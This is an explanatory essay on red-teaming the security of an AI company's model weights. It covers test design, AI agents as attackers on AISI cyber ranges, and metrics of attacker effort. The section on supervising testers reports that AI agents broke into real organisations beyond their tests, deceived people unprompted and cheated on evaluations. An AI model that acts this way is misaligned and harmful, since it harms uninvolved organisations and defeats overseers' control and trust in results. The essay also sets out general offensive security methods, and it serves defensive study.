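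Similar arithmetic can justify giving testers an insider's password. Nevo imagines a chief executive who is 98% confident that each of the 50 employees who can read the weights wouldn't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none would leak the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so there is nearly a two-thirds chance that at least one would. The 98% is only an illustration, but a company that lets 50 people read the weights can't easily dismiss a test in which one of them helps the attacker.

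Someone other than the security chief should approve the number of cards, since the chief has an interest in keeping it low. In the banking tests, the public authority has to agree before the control team gives a leg-up. No number will satisfy everyone, but the staged design partly avoids this problem because a reader who thinks three cards are too many can use the result for one.

### How should the testers work?

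Even a team given many advantages can be easy to beat. Nevo warns that it is very easy to run a red-team exercise that makes a company feel good but isn't reliable, and much of his advice is about how the team works.

The defenders shouldn't know about the test. The Commission reasons that staff who expect an attack are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the result. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), a bank that improperly tells its defenders may not receive the attestation it needs. The control team watches how the defenders respond. It should step in only if the response would do real harm or wrongly involve outsiders, for example if someone is about to shut down critical servers or call the police.

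Cards make this secrecy harder to keep. Someone has to create the account or open the connection, and an unexplained new administrator account may set off an alarm that a real exploit would not. The company should have someone on the control team prepare the access before the test. Otherwise the defenders may detect the setup rather than anything the testers do.

The team also needs a range of skills. Nevo wants testers who can break into buildings and deceive employees as well as hack. The Commission expects a team testing a bank to know about physical intrusion, manipulating staff and developing exploits. These skills can be cheap to use. According to Nevo, anyone can spend $180 on a USB cable with a hidden device that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. He is sure that if someone left one on a technology company's shelf of spare cables, an employee would plug it in. A team of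 only programmers might use a card on a machine that someone with the other skills could have reached with the cable.

Nevo thinks the testers' pay should depend partly on whether they succeed, which he says is unusual. A fixed fee gives them little reason to keep trying in the eleventh week. What counts as success also matters. He has heard organisations say that testers always get in but the defenders always notice them. Testers rewarded only for getting in have no reason to be quiet, so catching them is weak evidence that the defenders would catch a careful thief. The company could offer one bonus for copying the file and a larger one for copying it unnoticed.

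A team that earns a bonus for getting in will want as many cards as possible. This is another reason to fix the number in advance and have a referee decide whether the testers have played a card within the rules. The company should also cancel the bonus if the testers break the rules.

Nevo says that testers must come from outside the company if customers or a government will rely on the result. Robbins and colleagues give several reasons why developers shouldn't test their own work, including "You Can't Say Your Baby is Ugly". EU rules let banks use their own testers for some tests but require external ones for every third test, and a mixed team counts as internal. An outside firm isn't fully independent either, since the client pays it and may hire it again. Government testers, which some people propose for AI companies, would at least not need the repeat business.

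### When should the testers stop?

Most tests end on a date set in the contract. Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues (2024) write in *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* that military test teams usually continue until the money or time runs out, and that nobody then knows how much risk remains. Lardieri and colleagues work for Lockheed Martin, which builds many of the systems these teams attack.

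They suggest deciding when to stop a test by watching how quickly the testers find new problems. A team usually finds many in its first days and fewer later, roughly following an exponential curve. After a week, the company can fit a curve to the findings, estimate the eventual total, and plan to stop once the team has found 90% of it. In their example, this happens on about the ninth day. They also report that the best team size on recent Pentagon programmes was 9 to 14 testers, compared with the minimum of three for a European bank test.

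The method is a reasonable way to decide whether another week of testing is worth the money. It is much less useful for judging whether a system is safe from a state, because the curve flattens when this team runs out of ideas, even if flaws remain. Lardieri and colleagues acknowledge that teams regularly find critical problems late in a test. A red team may also find nothing for ten weeks and then get in. A new card can start the curve rising again at any point, because it lets the testers into a part of the network they haven't seen.

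### Did the team play the whole adversary?

A team may have the skill, the time and the cards and still not use them as the real attacker would. Sandia's *Red Team Methodology* warns that a red team able to imitate an adversary doesn't necessarily use that adversary's full range of behaviour in every test, and the client won't find out unless it has a written model of the adversary and keeps a record of what the testers did.

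Testers have ordinary reasons to do less than they could. They may prefer the tools they know, or avoid a slow method because they have a weekly progress meeting the next day. They also learn from each job, which usually makes them better, but Sandia's researchers point out that it can make the client's question harder to answer. A team that has tested the same company twice may go straight to the weak spots it already knows, which a newcomer wouldn't do.

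Sandia's recommended model covers the adversary's knowledge, access and resources, and less measurable things such as its motives and how much risk it will accept. The AI company could turn this model into a checklist. If the service it fears is known for patience and for recruiting employees, the list would include waiting for months between steps and approaching staff in person. After the test, the company would mark which items the team tried, which it rejected for a good reason and which it never got round to. If the team hacked skilfully for 24 weeks but never approached an employee, the result would be evidence about only part of what the adversary might do.

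Cards can't fill this gap, because the testers decide where to play them. A referee at the US embassy in Moscow might have let a red team assume that any piece of equipment it chose was bugged, but the team would still have had to think of choosing the typewriters.

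## Do AI attackers make the test cheaper or more telling?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the results and choose its next step. The company with the weights file might use one as a tester because a run often costs no more than a few hundred dollars and the company can repeat it. A human team already knows its way around the network on its second attempt, but an agent that keeps no notes between runs starts afresh every time. Ten runs therefore give a success rate, such as six break-ins out of ten, while a human team's first attempt gives only one result.

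Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often before their release. AISI has the models attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, to measure the models' hacking ability, whereas a company would use the same models to test its own network's defences.

### Thirty-two steps with nobody on guard

One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to reach the goal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. At $2,000 a day, that would cost about $5,000. Each run by an AI model stops after 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

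The comparison makes the agents look better than they were, because neither Opus model ever completed every step. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported the first full completions, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later results, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

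The range has no security staff or defensive software, and the models face no penalty for setting off alerts. They also start with access to the network, and AISI's experts planted the weaknesses that lead from one step to the next. A completion therefore shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack when a route exists and nobody interferes, but not that it could do so while a security team was trying to remove it from the network.

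A model's failure on such an easy network suggests that it would also fail on a similar one with defenders, at least with the same token budget. But AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so some models may have failed only because they ran out of tokens.

### A harder network falls too

In December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, a separate workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The goal was to take administrative control of the research network, and AISI planted no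 route to it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Range | Model | Break-ins | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
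| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The 95% confidence intervals in the last column are wide because ten runs is a small sample. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* first reported 2 completions out of 10 for GPT-5.5, and the difference between that and the later figure of 3 is well within the range of chance. This table alone is not enough evidence to rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is much less likely to be due to chance.

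GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Zero Energy still lacked important defences. No human or AI was watching the alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the newest security updates. The network also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. Some of these gaps made the attack easier, but real users and forgotten equipment usually help an attacker, so their absence may have made the network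 harder to enter.

AISI's range also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a "position of assumed compromise". Because the models were accidentally given this advantage, their success shows little about how hard it would have been to get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

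Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

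RAND's classes of attacker are based on the assumption that money, headcount and skill rise together. An AI agent weakens that link for any attack that needs only software. A run at $168 is well within the $1,000 that RAND allows OC1, the class of lone amateurs. For now, though, an amateur would have trouble getting GPT-6.2 Astra in the form AISI tested, with its safeguards switched off.

### Can the company buy certainty with more runs?

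Repeating a test makes the result depend much less on luck. A model with a 30% chance of breaking in on each run has a 97% chance of breaking in at least once in ten independent runs. A real attacker can also keep trying, provided failed attempts don't alert the defenders. AISI's ranges have no defenders, so a success rate measured there probably overstates what an attacker could gain by trying again.

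AI attackers also make some statistical claims affordable. To support the claim that an attacker succeeds at most 20% of the time, a company's defences would have to hold in 14 tests in a row. Those tests would cost $14 billion with RAND's top class of attacker. With GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 a run, they would cost $2,352, or somewhat more if failed runs use their whole budget. But the claim would then apply only to GPT-6.2 Astra with the same instructions, software and token limit.

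Runs of one model share that model's blind spots. If AISI had only had GPT-5.6 Sol, another hundred runs on Zero Energy would probably all have failed to break in. The network would have looked very secure, with a narrow confidence interval, even though GPT-6 Astra would still have got in every time. Running models from several companies should help a little, though they are trained on much of the same public text.

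Agents are more helpful for measuring the power of a test, which is very hard to do with people. The company could build ten copies of its network, each with a different weakness that its experts think a state might use, and run the agent ten times on every copy. At $168 a run, the hundred runs would cost $16,800. Suppose the agent breaks into seven of the copies nearly every time and never into the other three. The test's power is then about 0.7 for these kinds of weakness. An adviser who thought the real network had a 20% chance of withstanding a state should raise that to about 45% after the agent fails once to get in, and a further ninety failures should barely change that figure.

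Even 0.7 is probably too high, since the experts can plant only weaknesses they have thought of. The exercise would still be much better than guessing the power, and the company would learn which three kinds of weakness it has to test for in some other way.

### How do agents compare with professionals?

Simulated networks leave out much of what makes real ones hard to attack and defend. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten human professionals test a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. All of them started with a student's account. The researchers scored each valid flaw by how serious it was and how much skill it took to find and exploit.

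The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, ran in two versions. The better one, which combined models from three companies, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 flaws, and 9 were real. The other version used only OpenAI's GPT-5 and beat five of the professionals, but nearly half of its 11 reports were false alarms.

The study's abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS and $60 for a professional. The $18 version beat five people, but the version that came second overall cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional. The $60 figure is based on an average salary of about $125,000 a year, and a client who hires a testing firm pays much more than the tester's salary. The second-placed version was therefore probably cheaper than a hired professional, but the study's numbers don't show that it was three times cheaper.

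The agents and the people missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave control of some Windows machines through a web page. Both versions of ARTEMIS missed it, largely because they were poor at using graphical pages. But both versions got into an old server that none of the professionals did, because the professionals gave up when their browsers refused to open its page.

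Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once, so it had the skill to exploit them but had failed to look in the right places.

Results also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's coding tool, and none inside a third system. Two other agent systems refused to take part. If a company's agent fails to get in, someone should check whether it attempted the attack. A state can use models without safeguards, so a company that tests with a public version may be using a weaker attacker than the state has, even if the underlying model is the same.

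The test had other limits. It was short, and the university's technical staff knew about it and let through some actions they would normally have blocked. It used models from 2025, and later ones are much more capable, so ARTEMIS's weaknesses are a poor guide to the limits of current agents.

Most results with newer models on realistic equipment come from firms that sell security services. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen gave frontier models eight goals on a laboratory copy of a factory's control systems, and that they reached all eight. In one run, a model got from the outer defences to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done. The US weapons testers kept reporting similarly easy break-ins,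 though slower ones, and a factory has reason to worry about them whether or not its attackers use AI.

### Where software alone is no help

An agent can't walk into a building, replace a chip during delivery or spend five years as a trusted employee. If the company runs an agent a thousand times, it will have tested none of these routes, but it may treat the many runs in which its defences held as evidence that these routes are secure too.

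If AI agents take over searching, scanning and trying passwords, a company with a $600,000 budget could spend most of it on testers who enter buildings, approach employees and inspect equipment.

### What happens to a stockpile of zero-days?

AI models have become good at finding flaws that nobody had reported. Mozilla found 271 in Firefox 150 with the help of Mythos Preview, after finding 22 in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. The ratio is only a rough sign of progress, because the searches covered different versions, perhaps with different amounts of effort, and many of the flaws may be useless to an attacker. POWER Magazine's *Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic says Mythos Preview also found thousands of zero-days, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, for 27 years. Any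 intelligence service that had been keeping that flaw in reserve can presumably no longer rely on it.

If an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, as RAND's older estimate has it, an intelligence service that acquires ten a year holds about 69. If software makers use AI to find flaws in their own products and this cuts the average life to two years, the stock falls to 20. But if the service also uses AI and acquires thirty a year, it holds 60, nearly as many as before, and most of them are new. In this example, the service benefits less from saving up exploits and more from being able to find new ones.

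Attackers can also use a flaw after the vendor has fixed it, against customers who haven't installed the update, and they can study the update to find the flaw. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours. Some old equipment never receives updates, so exploits for it may remain useful for years.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation firm Irregular, reports that the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote a working exploit for it. A red team with such a model might find its own zero-day during the contract, where it would once have needed a card. Criminals may soon be able to do the same. A company that gives its testers no card when they play criminals, because it assumes only states have zero-days, should probably start giving them one.

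### How long does a hold last?

An unchanged network can become easier to break into as attackers improve. AISI tracks this improvement by estimating the length of cyber tasks, in human expert time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model moves the later estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

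Over the twelve months between two annual tests, task length grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months. The last column of the table starts from 16 minutes, AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Doubling time | Growth between annual tests | A 16-minute limit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 84 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |
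| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | about 2 hours |

Even these figures may be too low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. Its tests were no longer hard enough to measure them properly. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI's figures show that last year's AI tester was a much weaker attacker than this year's, so a network's success in keeping it out is now only weak evidence of security. A successful break-in remains evidence of a weakness until someone repairs the flaw. A model that can do tasks six times as long isn't six times as likely to get into a given network, though. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises without defenders, and a network might keep out both the old model and the new one, or neither.

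The company can respond by testing more often, which agents make affordable. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks agents can complete grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months. Fourteen runs every quarter at $168 each would cost less than $10,000 a year in model fees.

The company can also anticipate some attacks if it can get access to the best closed models with their safeguards off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in AISI's tests. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027. A company whose defences fail against a closed model today may have only a few months to fix them before many more attackers can use a similar model. A state that has its own advanced models, or has stolen someone else's, doesn't have to wait for open models to catch up.

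### Who is watching the tester?

Human testers stay within the rules of engagement partly because they could go to prison if they don't. AI agents have been less dependable, and in several tests during 2026 they reached real organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and gained access to its production database, and that versions of Anthropic's Claude entered other firms' systems. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (TechRadar) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

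OpenAI writes that its models reached the internet from some of these tests, which an outside firm had meant to keep offline. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI deliberately left the internet connected so that the agents would work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Some of the agents tried to deceive real people without being told to. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI's admission that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

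AISI also found agents cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the record of each break-in to confirm that the agent used a route that exists in the real network rather than a flaw in the simulation.

The price per run leaves out the cost of this supervision. In the university test, a researcher watched each agent the whole time and could stop it immediately, while one of the university's technical staff watched the network. No agent broke the rules. At the study's rate of $60 an hour, one person watching a 16-hour run costs $960, which is more than either version of ARTEMIS cost to run. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough.

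The company with the weights file has to be especially careful, because it would be telling an agent to find its most valuable file and copy it somewhere else. The safest test would use a copy of the network with a dummy file and no outside connection. But that copy would probably leave out the forgotten servers, the old password lists and the employees who open phishing emails.

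## Can strength be measured by the attacker's effort?

Suppose two companies each hire a red team, and both teams manage to copy the weights file. One team guesses a password on its second day, while the other works for five months and uses up two zero-days. The second company is harder to steal from, even though both tests had the same result.

The difference between them is usually called work factor, meaning the time, money, skill and risk it takes an attacker to reach a goal. Safes have long had ratings of this kind. *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?*, a Bellevue University blog post that calls for similar ratings for software, points out that Underwriters Laboratories specifies how long a safe must withstand a burglary attempt. A safe rated TL-30, for example, must resist people with ordinary hand and power tools for 30 minutes of working time, so its owner knows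 roughly how often a guard should walk past.

Some work factors can be calculated. There are 26^4, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would still need about five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit cipher key. These figures assume that guessing is the best way in. On a company network it almost never is, because an attacker can look for an unpatched server or a careless employee instead, and nobody knows beforehand how long that search will take.

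### Timing a red team

One way to find out is to record how much effort a red team puts into an attack. From July 1998, a team at Sandia played a terrorist group with limited funds in exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Schudel and Wood report the observations in *Modeling Behavior of the Cyber-Terrorist* (2000). In another paper that year, they proposed that "adversary work factor is a quantifiable metric" for comparing complex systems.

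The team spent most of its time gathering information about its targets, and gave up rather than launch an attack it considered too risky. Defenders can therefore raise the work factor by making attackers afraid of being noticed, even without blocking anything.

One exercise tested the idea that layers of defence add up. The attacking team mostly worked around the layers, and Schudel and Wood concluded that covering more routes of attack mattered more than stacking defences on one. Badly coordinated layers also interfered with each other, which the team could exploit to disrupt the system. Another exercise tested whether attackers need more effort when a network rearranges itself during an attack. Early data suggested that they do, partly because of unexpected results.

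The results came from one team in a handful of exercises, and Schudel and Wood wanted others to repeat the work. They also assumed an attacker who could raise at most a few million dollars and lacked intelligence services' most sophisticated methods, so even an exact measurement would apply only to an attacker weaker than a state.

Sandia's *Collect Data to Address Target Metrics* (2008), a set of training slides, divides the effort of an attack into discovery, development and execution. For a zero-day in a VPN, that might mean three months to find the flaw, three weeks to write the exploit and an afternoon to use it. Attacking the next victim with the same VPN would take only an afternoon. A state may have completed the first two stages years ago to attack somebody else, in which case a red team that starts from nothing will overestimate how much work the state still has to do.

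The slides treat money as a multiplier of other resources, because it is useful only once the attacker turns it into people, tools or access, and the attacker may spend it badly. Risk is even harder to put on the same scale. Sandia's *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008) grades attackers' commitment, from groups that won't risk capture to groups that will sacrifice members' lives. "Two experts, three months and a fair chance of prison" is a meaningful description of an attack, but the threat of prison hardly matters to an officer who works from a government building in their own country.

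A requirement can also specify how much attacker effort a system must withstand. Sanders described a military messaging system that had to keep all its critical functions running under sustained attack by a top-grade red team with three months of planning. It also had to stop 95% of attacks from reaching their objectives for 12 hours. Twelve hours may be enough for a military operation, but the owner of a weights file needs a much longer delay because a stolen copy might stay valuable for a year or more.

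*Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary* (Bodeau and Graubart, 2013), a MITRE report, found that the early "red team work factor" had been too vague for good comparisons and that people had made little use of its successor. Experimenters had also assumed such different environments that their results were hard to compare.

A measure of the attacker's effort also needs a date, because the median run through AISI's hardest range cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra.

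### Ceilings and floors

If five testers get in after twelve weeks, or 300 working days in total, the easiest way in takes people like them at most about 300 days. This gives an upper bound on the work factor, the effort an attacker needs to get in. If they don't get in, the test shows only that this team needed more than 300 days on the routes it tried. Another team might get in after ten days. A failed attempt therefore gives a lower bound for that team only, and a company worried about a state wants one that applies to every attacker.

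Measuring effort in days and dollars therefore has the same imbalance that Herley described for pass and fail. Most of the methods below are meant to get round it by finding a lower bound on the attacker's effort some other way.

### Students against the clock

In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson looked for a regular pattern in the time attackers need. They had undergraduates attack a computer system at Chalmers University in Sweden and recorded what the students did.

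Jonsson and Olovsson divided the students' attacks into three phases. While the students were learning, they rarely got in, and the researchers attributed any early breach to luck. In the standard phase, the students used methods that others had already worked out, and breaches came much faster. When those methods ran out, the students had to invent their own, and the success rate fell again.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. If the average time between breaches is *m* hours, the chance of going *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/*m*). If the average is ten hours, a student has about a 10% chance of achieving a breach in the next hour, whether the last one was five minutes or two days ago. Engineers use the same mathematics for parts that fail at a constant rate, and Jonsson and Olovsson suggested it might apply to security too.

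If break-ins happened at a constant rate per day of effort, a test without one would set a lower bound on the average effort needed. Three hundred tester-days without a break-in would give 95% confidence that the average is at least 100 days, because at an average of 100 days the chance of such a result is e^(−300/100), or about 5%. But an OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, or roughly 26,000 working days. At one breach per 100 days, it would get in 260 times on average.

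To support an average of 26,000 days in the same way, the testers would have to work for 78,000 days without getting in. That is 300 person-years of work, and would cost $156 million at $2,000 a day. If the average were exactly 26,000 days, an OC4 team would still have a 63% chance of at least one breach.

The rate was also constant only in the standard phase. Professional testers who have found nothing for weeks are probably in the innovative phase, where their past rate does little to predict when they will have their next idea. A state may still be in its standard phase at that point, because it has methods that the testers would have to invent. The students were beginners attacking a 1990s university system, so their data can't show how professionals or a state would do.

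Hannes Holm tested the exponential assumption on a much larger scale in "A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System" (2014). He analysed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the time between intrusions better than an exponential one did, and a Pareto distribution was a better fit for the time until a computer's first intrusion.

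Both distributions have long tails, so a few computers go uncompromised for a very long time. In a simple Pareto case, the chance of lasting beyond *t* years is proportional to 1/*t*. A computer that has stayed clean for one year has a 50% chance of staying clean for a second, while one that has stayed clean for nine years has a 90% chance of reaching ten. This probably reflects differences between users more than changes in the machines as they age, since careless users' computers tend to be compromised early and drop out of the clean group. Holm also found that the time to a computer's next compromise tended to get shorter with each previous one.

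His sample is far better than a class of students, but he measured calendar time until an intrusion rather than the attacker's effort. That time depends on how often anyone attacks as well as on how hard the attack is. His data also include only detected intrusions, so a computer that a state had quietly entered and stayed in would be counted as clean.

### What does an unclaimed million dollars prove?

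Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, proposed in 2002 that a market could supply the missing lower bound. He defined a system's "cost to break" as the least anyone would have to spend to find and exploit a flaw in it. If the owner offers a reward for a flaw and somebody claims it, the cost to break was presumably no higher than the reward. If nobody claims the reward while it stays open, the cost is presumably higher, since otherwise someone could have profited.

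One example of a ceiling is the $1 million that the exploit broker Zerodium offered in 2015 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely through the browser or a text message. About six weeks later, Zerodium announced that one team had earned the money.

For an example of a floor, the AI company could offer $1 million to anyone who copies a dummy weights file from its servers and explains how. A year passes and nobody does it. On Schechter's reasoning, the cost to break is above $1 million, provided that:

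- capable people heard about the offer and believed the company would pay
- they could judge roughly how much work it would take
- nobody else would have paid them more.

The last condition is doubtful when a broker pays $5 million to $7 million for the right set of iPhone exploits. Anyone who needs those exploits to get into an engineer's phone would lose money by giving them to the company instead of selling them to the broker.

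As with the cracking contests that Schneier criticised, an unclaimed reward doesn't mean that anyone tried hard. Someone who thinks they have a 10% chance of winning $1 million should spend no more than $100,000 on the attempt, which buys 50 days of work at $2,000 a day. If they expect rivals to get there first, they should spend less.

If a state values the weights at $500 million, a floor of $1 million is only 0.2% of that. The state could spend fifty times as much and still pay only a tenth of what it thinks the weights are worth. Both OC4 and OC5 operations have budgets well above $1 million. The reward would have to be hundreds of times larger before its going unclaimed would be evidence that the attack wasn't worth the state's money.

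Even a much larger reward wouldn't persuade a state that already had a way in to reveal it. The state would keep the flaw secret, as it would with a bug bounty, so the reward would go unclaimed in the case the company fears most. A normal reward also wouldn't pay out for bribery. If an engineer would sell a copy for $500,000, the real cost to break is already below the supposed floor.

A reward as large as $50 million might also tempt an employee to plant a flaw and have a friend discover it.

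For attackers who would sell what they find, the method still has the great advantage of producing a number in dollars.

### Points for difficulty

Governments and manufacturers already use a formal score for effort. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and firewalls. Licensed laboratories attack the product and give each attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. The general method in version 3.1 adds the points together.

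In a hypothetical example, a sealed box stores the key to the encrypted weights. An evaluator finds that one expert could extract the key in six weeks. The expert would need specialised laboratory equipment, design documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement, and access to the box, which would be moderately difficult to get.

| Factor | This attack | Points | Top category |
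|---|---|---|---|
| Time | six weeks | 7 | 19, more than six months |
| Expertise | one expert | 6 | 8, experts in several fields |
| Knowledge | restricted documents | 3 | 11, critical secrets |
| Access | moderate | 4 | 10, difficult |
| Equipment | specialised | 4 | 9, several custom-built tools |
| Total | | 24 | 57 |

An attack that scores 20 to 24 requires "high" attack potential, so the box counts as resistant only to "moderate" potential. To count as resistant to "high" potential, the top grade, it must have no known practical attack that scores below 25. If the expert needed custom-built equipment, worth 7 points instead of 4, the total would be 27 and the box would pass.

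The top categories are wide, so the grade may not cover state-level attackers even though it sounds as if it should. Seven months and ten years of work both score 19. One expert who works for seven months with public documents, ordinary equipment and unlimited access to the product scores 25 (19 for time and 6 for expertise), so a product that this attack defeats could still receive the top grade. Any OC4 operation could afford to hire that expert, and so could a criminal syndicate.

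The score also covers only attacks that the laboratory found. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on security chips from Infineon. The chips' cryptographic software took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret values, so Roche could record a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements and later work out a secret key from them. He needed physical access to the chip and about €10,000 of equipment. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels.

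A good evaluation probably still removes many easier attacks, and it has different laboratories describe difficulty in the same terms. A buyer can reasonably prefer a box with a score of 27 to one with a score of 15. But the certificate covers the box in a particular configuration, and the attacker may target the server that is allowed to request the key from it.

### Counting the flaws nobody has found

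Another approach is to estimate how many flaws remain, without considering the attacker. "STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery" (Böhme, 2018) takes the mathematics for this from ecology. An ecologist can judge how complete a list of butterfly species is by how often a new catch adds to it. When almost every catch is a familiar species, the list is probably close to complete.

Each distinct behaviour that a fuzzer's random inputs produce in a program can count as a species. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives the chance that the next input will produce something new:

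chance of something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. If a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and 20 behaviours have appeared once, the chance is 20 in 10 million, or two in a million. A related formula gives a minimum for the number of behaviours not yet seen. If 10 behaviours have appeared twice, that minimum is 20² / (2 × 10), or 20.

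This gives the company a figure for what another week of the same testing would find, as does the curve that Lardieri and colleagues fit to a red team's findings. Böhme and two colleagues warned in 2021 that the figure is harder to calculate for fuzzers that learn from what they find, because the chances of finding something new change during the test.

The estimate is much less reliable against a purposeful attacker, because the two-in-a-million figure applies to random inputs from this fuzzer. Someone who reads the code can directly target whichever of the 20 unseen behaviours is dangerous.

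The fuzzer must also be able to detect a flaw when it triggers one. Böhme describes an image-cropping tool that Google introduced on Android phones in 2018. In 2023 researchers found that the tool had kept the cropped-out part of the picture in the file, so people who thought they had cut out a credit card number might have sent it to strangers. The flaw didn't make the program crash, so a tester who counted crashes would have missed it.

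Human testers can use a version of the method in which two teams work separately. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are left. But if two teams with identical training both found the same 20 flaws, the estimate would be 20 × 20 / 20, or 20, which implies that none are left even if both teams missed the same flaws.

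OpenBSD shows how measuring strength by the attacker's effort can mislead over a longer period. In "Milk or Wine" (2006), Andy Ozment and Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD flaw reports and found that people reported fewer flaws in its original code over time. This is good evidence that the people looking at the time were running out of flaws they could find. But the flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found after 27 years would have been in OpenBSD for most of the study.

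### Bellovin's objection

In "On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics" (2006), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued that trying to measure software's strength by the attacker's effort was misguided. Physical strength is measurable because the effort needed to defeat each barrier adds up. A thief who has to get through two steel doors needs roughly the sum of the times needed for each. Software lacks this property because it is brittle, so a single flaw can make a strong defence worthless and may let the attacker bypass every layer at once.

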